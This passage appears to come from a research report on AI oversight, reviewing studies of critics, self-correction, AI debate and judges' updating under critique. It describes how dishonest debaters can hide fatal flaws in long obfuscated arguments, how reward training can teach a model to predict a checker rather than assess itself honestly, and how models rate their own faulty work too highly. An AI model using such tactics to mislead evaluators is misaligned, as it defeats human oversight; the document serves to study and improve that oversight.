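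Using several different critics can expose more errors, as it did in the tests on research papers, but it also adds false objections. Rechecking some of the claims on which evaluator and critic agree takes less work. Gorbett and colleagues ranked such claims by the less certain model's confidence. Among the least certain tenth, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all agreed claims. This ranking cannot identify errors when both models are confident, so a developer would also need to recheck a random sample of agreed claims.

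### A human evaluator and a model critic

Most of this evidence concerns pairs of models. If people and models tend to make different mistakes, a model may be a better critic for a human evaluator than for another model. *Can You Trust What You See?* offers some support from a test on real and AI-generated photographs. Four models made strongly correlated errors, while people's errors were largely uncorrelated with the models'. The models never mistook a real photograph for a fake, but people did 36% of the time.

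A weak critic can miss most of an evaluator's errors even if the two tend to make different mistakes. People accepted 51.5% of the fakes from one of the best image generators as real, and the models accepted 94.1% on average. These shares add up to 145.6%, so at least 45.6% of the fakes must have fooled both people and models. A model critic would therefore have missed most of the fakes that fooled people.

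Physicians and language models differ more usefully in medical diagnosis, where each lists some of the correct diagnoses that the other misses. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five language models on 2,133 written cases. Individual physicians failed to list the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models listed it in 31% to 51% of those cases, depending on the model. When the models missed the diagnosis, physicians listed it in 30% to 38% of cases.

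In the study by Zöller and colleagues, a model critic could have suggested the right diagnosis in a third to a half of the cases that a physician missed. But the figures imply a correlation of about 0.3 between physicians' and models' errors. This is close to what Gorbett and colleagues found between models, although the tasks are too different for an exact comparison. The study combined the diagnoses by a formula and did not show physicians the models' suggestions. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now several generations old.

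*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) suggests that people and newer models have different weaknesses. Across 19 types of question, the types people found hardest tended to be the ones models found easiest (rank correlation −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models had trouble counting objects and reading text in images. Only the order of difficulty is comparable, because people and models answered different sets of questions, and the questions were written to make models fail. The pattern suggests that a model may be good at catching a person's errors in logic but poor at catching their errors about what is in a picture.

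None of these three studies had a model criticise a verdict that a person was confident in. The overlap could be larger than average on such verdicts. Language models learn from human writing, so they can absorb popular misconceptions. If developers train a critic on human ratings of its critiques, they may reward it for objections that people already find plausible. Planting known errors, as OpenAI did to train CriticGPT, reduces this risk.

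A developer could measure how often the critic shares evaluators' confident errors by having experts check a random sample of labels that the evaluators gave with high confidence. The overlap is the share of the wrong labels that the critic also accepts. The experts would need better evidence or more time than the evaluators had, because otherwise they might make the same errors.

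## Models that criticise their own work

The easiest critic to use is the model that wrote the answer, but its review can fail for two reasons. The model may not know enough to see the error. For example, it may believe that a divisor of a product always divides one of the factors, as the faulty proof about 12 assumes. Or it may know that this rule holds only for prime divisors, and object when someone else misapplies it, but fail to check its own text for the same mistake. Changing the prompt can help only with the second problem, by getting the model to use knowledge it already has.

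### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these failures by putting the same wrong answer either in the model's own turn, as if the model had just written it, or in the user's message. The model then continues its turn or replies to the user. If a model corrects "1 + 1 = 3" in the user's message but not in its own turn, lack of knowledge cannot explain the failure.

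Let A_own be the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer when the error is in its own turn, and A_user the share when the error is in the user's message. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − A_own / A_user

A model's blind spot score is 0 if it corrects errors in the user's message and in its own turn equally well, and 1 if it never corrects errors in its own turn. On school mathematics problems, the small model Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% when the error was in its own turn, a score of 0.97.

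The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school problems into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake, and 448 harder problems with real mistakes by language models. Tsui tested 14 models that were not trained to reason at length before answering, and their blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table gives their average accuracy.

| Questions | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's own turn | Own turn, followed by "Wait" |
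|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word does not indicate what is wrong, so the models must already have had the knowledge to correct most of these errors. But every answer in the benchmark is wrong, so the test does not measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

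Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Developers usually train models on polished answers, and in five common training sets the typical example contains no word such as "wait" or "however" that could mark a correction. Training Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 examples that contain corrections cut its blind spot by 76%.

Reasoning models, which learn to write out a long chain of thought before they answer, had a small blind spot. For some it was slightly negative, meaning they corrected errors in their own turn slightly more often than errors in the user's message. Qwen3-14B, which can run with reasoning on or off, recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own turn with reasoning off and 84.3% with it on.

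### Errors that the model really made

The 64.5% figure comes from errors that someone else wrote and attributed to the model, so it is not an estimate of how often models overlook their own mistakes. To get closer to such an estimate, Tsui collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the type of question, so they knew enough to catch at least that many. Missing knowledge may explain much of the rest, though the test cannot confirm this.

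Reasoning models also rarely correct an answer once they have reached it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. In each solution, they found where the model first reached an answer and tracked what it wrote afterwards. More than 90% of the rechecks confirmed the previous answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the total but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

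Many of the first answers were right and needed no correction, so these figures understate how well the models dealt with their errors. If 75% of first answers were right, for example, a gain of 1.4 to 3.5 points would mean that the models corrected a net 6% to 14% of the wrong ones, which is still low. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) examined the same stage in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. In DeepSeek-R1, checking after the answer fixed only five failed answers, all by changing their format.

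These results are compatible with the small blind spot that Tsui found in reasoning models, because the errors in that benchmark were often ones the model would not have made itself. A reasoning model works at length before giving its first answer and may correct its easier mistakes along the way, so the errors that remain are more likely to be ones it cannot detect. Kang and colleagues also found that training on examples with more rechecking improved accuracy by about four points, almost entirely by improving first answers.

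The pattern is older than reasoning models. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and found no convincing case, in general tasks, of a model improving its best answer through prompted self-criticism alone. Some apparent successes used the answer key. In one, the system compared each answer with the key and told the model whether it was right. In another, the model stopped revising once its answer was correct, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Others made the first answers needlessly poor, for example by giving the model faulty examples for its first attempt and good ones for the revision.

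Self-correction did work when reliable feedback came from outside, such as from running a program or searching the web. It also worked when an answer could be split into parts that were easy to check, like a list of politicians born in New York. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that models could revise well once they had reliable feedback, and that producing the feedback was the bottleneck. They therefore thought the premise of Saunders and colleagues, that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it, held only for certain tasks.

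### Review in a fresh session

If a model overlooks errors partly because they appear in its own turn, a developer can move the text into a user's message. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write fixes for real software problems and rate from 0 to 10 how likely each fix was to be correct. They ran the software's tests to see which fixes worked, then scored how well the ratings separated good fixes from bad ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.99 when the model saw its code in a new conversation, as part of a user's message, 0.92 when it rated the code later in the same conversation, and 0.89 when it did so in the same reply.

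The drop came mainly from higher ratings for faulty code, the ratings that matter for confident errors. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference by itself, but the code's position in the conversation did matter. Giving the model more room to reason did not reliably help. On this task, unlike the mathematics in Tsui's test, the models evidently had most of the knowledge they needed.

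*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested fresh sessions on a wider range of work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces: Python functions, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each piece, such as counting Saturdays in a business-day calculator. The same model reviewed each piece under four conditions, in three runs. The table gives the share of planted errors it found, the share of its reports that matched a planted error, and F1, which combines the two.

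| Review | Errors found | Reports that matched | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, text only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, once | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original instructions | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

A fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). It did not reliably beat a single review in the same session (p = 0.26), which found slightly more of the errors than the second review did. An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage over all three alternatives. Song then re-examined the records, could not confirm that one run of the single same-session review was unedited model output, and excluded it. With that run included, the advantage over a single review would still be statistically significant.

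The comparison has other weaknesses. Language could have shifted the results either way, because the model reviewed in Korean in the original session and in English in the fresh ones, and the program that matched reports to errors used Korean descriptions. The errors were also planted, and Khullar and colleagues found the bias strongest when models judged work they had just produced and much weaker for work from elsewhere. This may be why a fresh session helped less in Song's experiment than in theirs.

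A fresh session removes the conversation but does not change the model's knowledge. When Song used the method on a draft of the paper itself, the first fresh session found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that contradicted the tables. It found no problems with the references, but another session that focused on them found wrong or invented author names in seven of the 15 entries. Song suggests that models tend to let such errors pass because they cannot verify a citation without outside tools.

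### Training a model to admit its errors

Developers can also reward a model for judging its own work accurately. Shao and colleagues did this with DeepSeek's proof-writing model, which had tended to approve its own flawed proofs. They trained it to follow each proof with a written assessment and a score of its own. A separate checker gives the proof a score s, which is 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor faults and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The model gives itself a score s′, and the checker rates the quality of the written assessment, m, from 0 to 1. If the output has the right format, the reward is

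R = 0.76·s + 0.24·(1 − |s′ − s|)·m

If the proof has a fatal flaw (s = 0), a model that claims the proof is perfect receives no reward, while one that describes the flaw accurately receives 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns the full reward of 1. The model therefore gains by finding and fixing its errors before it finishes, and by admitting the ones it cannot fix.

After training, the model improved its proofs over as many as seven rounds of revision based on its own criticism. In a larger search for the hardest problems, it produced 64 proofs of each, checked every proof 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Expert graders judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. On the problems it failed to solve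 fully, it could usually identify the real faults in its own proofs.

The knowledge behind these admissions came partly from mathematicians, who scored the proofs on which the checker was first trained. An automated procedure replaced them in the last two rounds of training. When the checker is wrong, the reward favours the wrong self-assessment. If the checker passes a flawed proof (s = 1), a model that calls the proof perfect can earn the full reward, while one that correctly gives itself a 0 earns only 0.76. This training teaches a model to predict the checker's verdict, which matches an honest assessment only when the checker is right.

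Later systems also check their own proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which writes, verifies and revises proofs. In a study of 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Aletheia solved four open ones on its own. Experts still had to sort through many candidate solutions. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), only 6.5% of 200 candidates from that study were "meaningfully correct", which is a stricter standard than being free of mistakes, so the other 93.5% were not all faulty.

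### What an admission offers a confident evaluator

An evaluator who is sure that an answer is right has no reason to ask its author about possible flaws. If a developer requests a self-critique of every answer, the author may point out a flaw that the evaluator missed. The grader of the proof about 12 would then receive a note that the step fails for m = 6 without having to ask. Such an admission may be more credible than an outsider's objection, because an author who benefits from approval has little reason to invent a flaw.

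How much this helps depends on how many of its own errors a model can detect. In the previous section's example, an evaluator passes 1,000 answers with 95% confidence, and 50 are wrong. If the model that wrote them detects 10% of its errors, near the top of the range that Tsui found for small models, it flags five. The error rate among the answers it doesn't flag falls only from 5% to 4.5%. If it also flags 1% of its 950 right answers, about two-thirds of its flags are false. If training raised the share of errors it detects to 60%, with the same rate of false flags, it would flag 30 errors and about three-quarters of its flags would be correct.

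The true figure for confident errors could be lower or higher than either of these figures, because none of the experiments selected answers that an outside evaluator had confidently passed. If the author and the evaluator hold the same false belief, self-critique doesn't change the label. A new prompt, a fresh session or training to admit errors can bring out what the author already knows, but new information has to come from elsewhere, such as a program that tests the claim or a source that the author reads. An author's failure to find fault with its own answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

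## Whether confident evaluators change their minds when shown a critique

An evaluator may keep a wrong verdict even after a critic describes the error exactly. To measure how often this happens, researchers record the evaluator's verdict and confidence, present arguments against the verdict, and then ask for the verdict again. A change from wrong to right is a *beneficial update* and a change from right to wrong is a *harmful update*, and the rate of either is hard to interpret without the other.

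### Debates about COVID-19 claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of this kind in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They screened 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19, and half held sceptical ones, such as that the virus is man-made and that vaccines or masks do not work. The judges assessed claims that experts had already checked against scientific papers, such as that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks.

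Judges first marked a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Then either two copies of GPT-4o debated the claim for three rounds, or one copy acted as an unopposed consultant. Judges could ask questions in both formats. The models could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, while the judges saw only the arguments. Judges then gave a second verdict and confidence rating. The study had 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions, which took about 11 minutes each.

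Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream and sceptical judges each gained about seven points from debate. The gain depended much more on how sure judges were at the start than on which of these groups they belonged to.

| Session | Confidence at first | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts lost | Accuracy before and after |
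|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0–40 | 16 of 26 (61.5%) | 4 of 34 (11.8%) | 57% → 77% |
| Debate | 40–70 | 35 of 70 (50.0%) | 18 of 89 (20.2%) | 56% → 67% |
| Debate | 70–100 | 23 of 69 (33.3%) | 21 of 160 (13.1%) | 70% → 71% |
| Consultancy | 0–40 | 15 of 28 (53.6%) | 11 of 27 (40.7%) | 49% → 56% |
| Consultancy | 40–70 | 33 of 71 (46.5%) | 31 of 87 (35.6%) | 55% → 56% |
| Consultancy | 70–100 | 31 of 74 (41.9%) | 43 of 161 (26.7%) | 69% → 63% |

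Rahman and colleagues report the update rates and the final accuracies. The starting accuracies and the counts in this table are calculations from those figures. If s is the starting accuracy of the confident judges in the debates, then

0.707 = s·(1 − 0.131) + (1 − s)·0.333

which gives s ≈ 0.70. The counts are whole numbers that reproduce all the published percentages.

After the debates, confident judges corrected a third of their wrong verdicts, and they were more than twice as likely to abandon a wrong verdict as a right one. But far more of their initial verdicts were right, so they made almost as many new errors (21) as they corrected (23), a net gain of two correct verdicts in 229 sessions.

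With these update rates, debate improves accuracy only if more than about 28% of the confident verdicts are initially wrong (13.1 / (13.1 + 33.3)). The actual share was 30%. Debate would lower accuracy for an evaluator whose confident verdicts are rarely wrong. If 50 of 1,000 confident verdicts were wrong, the same rates would correct about 17 of them and spoil about 124 of the correct ones.

That comparison is unfavorable to critics because one debater always argued for the false side, so every correct verdict was challenged. A critic that could stay silent would leave most correct verdicts unchallenged. Suppose a critic objects to 70% of the 50 errors and only 10% of the 950 correct labels, and persuades confident evaluators at the rates in the table. It would correct about 12 errors and overturn about 12 correct labels. Even a fairly selective critic would therefore produce no net gain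 at that error rate, unless evaluators were better than these judges at telling sound objections from false ones.

### A critic with and without an opponent

The consultancy sessions give some idea of how judges respond when nobody answers the critic. In 223 of them, the consultant argued against the judge's first verdict. Judges switched to the correct verdict 74.7% of the time when the consultant was right, but they also abandoned a correct verdict 50.7% of the time when the consultant was wrong.

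In the debates, one side always defended the judge's first verdict. Across all levels of confidence, judges corrected 45% of their wrong verdicts and abandoned 15% of their right ones, according to the counts above. With an unopposed critic, evaluators corrected more errors but abandoned so many more right verdicts that accuracy fell. A defender seems to make evaluators harder to persuade, especially when the critic is wrong.

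Confident judges had a higher rate of beneficial updates after consultancy than after debate (41.9% against 33.3%), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). They also had a higher rate of harmful updates after consultancy (26.7% against 13.1%), and the statistical evidence for that difference is much stronger. Their final accuracy was 70.7% after debate and 63.4% after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues report p < 0.01 for the difference in accuracy, but the counts imply a p-value of about 0.09.

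A more serious weakness of the comparison is that all 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Practice and selection may therefore account for part of debate's advantage, and less careful evaluators might abandon more correct verdicts than these judges did.

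Judges with mainstream views who kept a wrong verdict became more confident in it, by 9.9% after debate and by 20.0% after consultancy. An unsuccessful critique can therefore make an error harder to catch, because a filter that flags low-confidence verdicts becomes even less likely to flag it.

### Unfamiliar topics and weaker beliefs

Carro and colleagues chose topics on which most people have no strong views, such as exascale computing, lab-grown embryo models and supersonic passenger flight. In one item, judges had to decide whether the United States in the 1970s had banned supersonic passenger flights, which was true, or had funded research into them and given up because they were not viable, which was false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides in three turns of up to 100 words each.

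The study had 507 human participants in five experiments, but only 92 of them answered the same question before and after a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Of the 54 people who were wrong at first, 19 corrected themselves, and four of the 38 who were right changed to the wrong answer. After consultancy, accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, though average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

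The 16-point gain was larger than the seven points in the COVID-19 debates mainly because 59% of the first answers were wrong, which left a lot to correct. The update rates, 35% beneficial and 11% harmful, are close to those of Rahman and colleagues' confident judges. If only 30% of the first answers had been wrong, the same rates would have added about three points. The starting accuracy was also below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the rise may have been chance, and no control group answered twice without hearing arguments.

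Carro and colleagues split judges into more and less confident groups at three cutoffs (the median, 50 and 70). The less confident group gained more at every cutoff, by 3.8 to 4.6 percentage points, but none of these differences was statistically significant (all p > 0.15). The direction matches the COVID-19 results, but the difference is much smaller, possibly because the topics were unfamiliar. The average starting confidence was only 58 out of 100, and someone fairly sure about embryo models is probably less attached to the answer than someone sure about vaccines.

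Confidence after a debate was a better guide to accuracy, but still an unreliable one. In a larger sample that also included people who later discussed the debate in groups, 61.3% of all post-debate verdicts were right. The share rose to 75.0% among verdicts with a confidence of at least 85, so a quarter of these were wrong even after the judges had read the case against them.

### When the evaluator already knows the AI's answer

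In both these experiments, judges formed their own opinion before hearing from a model. But people who grade AI outputs usually start from the model's answer, and often know the model is right most of the time. *Confirmation bias* reports two experiments on this situation, with questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the constructed language Lojban.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four two-option questions each and gave a probability for each answer. They then talked to an OpenAI model about the question and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, asked directly, got exactly three of the four right. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation.

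These arguments made people less willing to adopt the model's answer. Based on the average change in each group, someone who began undecided would have ended at about 83% in favour of that answer without the arguments and 74% with them. People who read both cases were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001), where a critic is most needed.

That last result came from an analysis the researchers had not planned, and the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. People who read them finished at 73% and the others at 69%, while the model alone scored 75%. The abstract of the version of *Confirmation bias* published in 2026 does not mention the benefit.

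The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, the participant drew out contradictions, combined information from several questions, or both. Catching a contradiction gives an evaluator a reason to doubt a confident answer, but this method fails when the model's wrong claims are consistent with each other.

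The second experiment gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each, with more time and no opposing argument. For each one, they recorded an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that might help them check its answer.

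After their research, participants in both groups became more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Offering some of them $15 for each right answer did not prevent this. The researchers suspect that participants took support for any part of the model's reasoning as support for its conclusion. For example, a wrong legal answer may cite three real rules and misapply one of them, so a reader who looks up all three will mostly find support for the answer.

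The list of questions didn't help either. Final accuracy was 73% with it and 74% without it. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so the experiment tested weak guidance. Still, the result suggests that asking a confident evaluator to check an answer works less well than giving them a specific objection. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, and the best two outscored all 106 participants in the main experiment.

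### Why confident errors are sometimes the easiest to correct

Research on memory seems to suggest the opposite. When people answer a general-knowledge question wrongly and then see the right answer, they are more likely to remember the correction if they were sure of their original answer. Psychologists call this the *hypercorrection effect*, and many experiments have found it in children and adults.

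Metcalfe and Eich (2019), in *Memory and truth*, tested what happens when a correction may be false. In five experiments, Columbia University students answered questions, rated their confidence, and then had two seconds to learn a word shown in red. The word was either the right answer or a plausible wrong one. Later, the students had to recall the red word and then give the answer they believed was true.

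The researchers measured the effect with a gamma correlation, which compares pairs of questions that differ both in the student's confidence and in whether the student later recalled the red word. Gamma is the share of pairs in which the student recalled the red word for the more confident answer, minus the share in which the student recalled it for the less confident one. In the first experiment, gamma was 0.29 for errors followed by the right answer, so the correction students remembered was the one for the more confident error in about 65% of such pairs.

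However, when students had been right and the red word was false, greater confidence never made the false word easier to remember, and in one experiment made it harder. The students seem either to have known something about their answers that their confidence ratings did not capture, or to have recognised that the red word was false when they saw it. Similarly, Rahman and colleagues' confident judges gave up wrong verdicts more readily than right ones.

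The protection did not extend to people who were already wrong. When students made an error and then saw a different wrong answer, those more confident in their error again tended to remember the red word better. Metcalfe and Eich explain this with a question about the largest American state east of the Mississippi. Someone who answers "Minnesota" and sees "Georgia" may realise that Minnesota is too far west. Someone who answers "Georgia" and sees "Texas" knows at once that Texas is west of the river. But someone who answers "Minnesota" and is unsure where the river runs may accept "Texas" because it is large.

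Students can also remember a correction without believing it. The last part of each experiment, in which students gave the answer they thought was true, is closer to what an evaluator does with a critique.

| Experiment | Told whether the red word was true? | Right in the end after an error and a true word | Right in the end after a right answer and a false word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 48% | 60% |
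| 3 | No | 56% | 69% |
| 4 | No | 42% | 87% |
| 2 | Yes | 66% | 85% |
| 5 | Yes | 63% | 99% |

Students who weren't told whether the word was true corrected roughly half of their errors and lost between 13% and 40% of their right answers. The advantage of confident errors also nearly disappeared. For errors followed by the right answer, gamma on the final test was 0.08 to 0.10 and statistically significant in only one of three experiments, compared with 0.25 and 0.35 when students were told.

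So hypercorrection depends largely on people accepting the feedback as the answer. A teacher, an answer key or a failed program test can have that authority. A critique usually does not, because the evaluator knows the critic may be wrong, and in a debate an opponent says so. But if the evaluator can check the critique, as with "try m = 6" for the proof about 12, they can work out the correction themselves. An evaluator who was very confident in the error may then remember the correction especially well, though no experiment described here tested that directly.

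### Model evaluators

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) separated two possible influences on whether an AI judge keeps its verdict, which were seeing its first answer and receiving advice about it. They asked models two-option questions about the latitude of cities and calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the options. The model then received advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%, and answered again. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. The model could see its first answer in half of the cases, and in the other half the researchers had replaced it with "xx".

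When the advice disagreed with its first answer, Gemma 3 12B, the model studied most closely, changed its answer 85.0% of the time if the first answer was hidden and 39.2% if it was visible. When the advice was blank and the first answer was visible, the model never changed its answer, and its confidence rose even though it had received no new information.

In another test, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes displayed a wrong answer as if the model had given it. The model changed the answer 74.5% of the time in those cases, compared with 8.8% when its own right answer was displayed, so it was not simply copying what it saw. On a question it could easily check, seeing a wrong answer presented as its own did not usually stop it from correcting the error.

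The same model gave opposing advice too much weight. An ideal evaluator facing two options, with an adviser whose errors are independent of its own, should switch only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. If it is 80% sure and a 70% accurate adviser disagrees, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

and it should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma switched more often than not until its confidence reached 96% against an adviser of that accuracy. Against an adviser no better than a coin toss, the turning point was 77%, when it should have been 50%. On average, its confidence moved 2.6 times as far as it should have after disagreement, but only 1.1 times as far after agreement.

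GPT-4o also changed its answer less often when the answer was visible, and it gave opposing advice too much weight. All the models in the study are now old, and the advice was an answer without reasons, so a critique that gives reasons might have a different effect. The results complicate the case for a fresh session, which helped models judge their own work in the previous section. Hiding an earlier verdict makes a model judge more open to a sound critique, but also more likely to abandon a right answer when challenged.

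Carro and colleagues tested argued debates with newer model judges. Some judges had no instructions about what to believe, while others had a system prompt that gave them a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. The table shows their accuracy before and after the debate.

| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
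| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Among judges without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 was the only one of five commercial models whose accuracy rose significantly. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4b, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and these judges probably knew most of the relevant facts already.

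The judges with false beliefs resemble confident evaluators more closely, and two of the three in the table moved further from the truth after reading both sides. They may have used the debate to support the position they already held. However, the prompt told them to answer from the assigned perspective and also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so some of their resistance may come from following the first instruction. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic profiles and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges, and with debate it reached 78.5%, compared with 69.8% without a profile. Results from models playing a believer depend on how the researchers set up the role.

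### Panels of evaluators

If one confident evaluator resists a sound critique, others may accept it. This is one reason to use the juries described earlier in discussing judge hacking, and Carro and colleagues tested several versions. They first formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and took a majority vote in each. The vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after. Giving more weight to confident members produced a similar gain, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

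In half of these groups, most members had started with a false general belief about the topic. The majority vote in those groups was correct 19.4% of the time before members read the case for the true answer and 41.7% of the time afterward, so it was still wrong more often than right. In a separate experiment, discussion did not improve accuracy. People read a debate and then talked it over in small groups for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion.

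The accuracy of a panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some assigned true beliefs and others false ones, fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when the copies had to reach a consensus after the debate. Without that requirement, a judge in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. Panels of seven copies were no more accurate than panels of three.

In panels of three that mixed models from several companies, the pattern reversed, and minority judges gave up wrong answers more often (25.8%) than right ones (18.7%). In mixed panels of seven, deliberation raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The members of the mixed panels also had different demographic profiles, so the experiment does not show whether the variety of models or of profiles made the difference. It seems safer for developers to collect each evaluator's verdict before any discussion, so that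 a correct dissent stays on record even if the dissenter later gives in.

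## Critiques that the evaluator cannot check

Any grader can settle the dispute over the proof about 12 by trying m = 6, but many sound critiques are harder to check. A critic may object that an estimate deep in a long proof fails in a special case, or that a study used the wrong statistical test, and the evaluator may lack the knowledge or time to check the objection. The evaluator can then accept a false objection to a correct answer or dismiss a sound objection to a wrong one.

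An evaluator who cannot follow a critique has to decide on other grounds, such as trust in the critic, how expert the critique sounds, or what the evaluator believed beforehand. These grounds can be much the same for sound and false objections. In the first section's formula, the acceptance rates a and h would then both equal some rate t, and the net change in accuracy becomes

t·(e·d − (1 − e)·f)

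With the illustrative numbers used there, the bracket is negative, so accuracy falls as an evaluator trusts the critic more. At the 3.5% error rate of GPT-6's confident labels, accuracy could fall by as much as 7.2 points.

One remedy is to ignore any critique that gives the evaluator nothing to check. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires each critique to include a *witness* that a verifier can confirm within a fixed budget. The witness might be a counterexample, a failing test, or two incompatible readings of an ambiguous question. A critic may also point to a gap that prevents checking, such as an undefined symbol. The rule screens out many false objections, but also sound ones for which the critic has no short witness.

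### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Sometimes the critic knows that an answer is wrong but cannot find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano report this problem in *Debate update*. In 2020, they had people debate physics questions before human judges, and they changed the rules to stop several dishonest tactics, such as evasion and ambiguity. But a dishonest debater could still often build a long argument with a fatal error that the honest debater could not locate. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

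In the prime-counting debate described earlier, Bob could always tell which half of the range Alice had miscounted. Now let x be a number with hundreds of digits, the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that x is not prime, but does not reveal its factors. Alice claims that x is prime, divides the possible factors into ten intervals, and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong somewhere, but to say where, he would have to factor x, which could take far more computing time than he has. Whichever interval he picks, Alice can divide it again, and the debate will almost certainly end on a small claim that is true.

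Barnes and Christiano found that debaters could build such arguments for every physics question they studied. A debater picks a relevant sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts the sub-claim, argues that it supports the answer, and then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After many rounds, the argument may rest on several false claims, but the debater does not know which they are and so cannot reveal them.

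Spot checks do not help much. If one step of a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is sound, and the two cases would look almost the same to the judge. The judge will therefore either reject some sound arguments by siding with the critic or accept some obfuscated ones by siding with the author.

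A careful evaluator can be confidently wrong about a long argument. If each of 1,000 steps has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the evaluator can rightly be 99.9% sure of each step, yet the chance that all of them are right is 37%.

Barnes and Christiano concede that an honest debater could easily expose the factoring trick by explaining that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it, so failing to find a factor proves little. They found no similar way to expose the physics arguments. They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They doubt that many important decisions have arguments of either kind. An expert may be justifiably 90% sure of an answer but unable to write out the reasons in steps that a layperson could verify.

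### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond to this problem with *prover-estimator debate*, which changes who has to find the flaw. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator, and Bob no longer has to choose a sub-claim to attack.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice divides the claim into sub-claims, and Bob gives a probability for each.
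3. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the last two steps on that sub-claim until it is simple enough for a human to judge.

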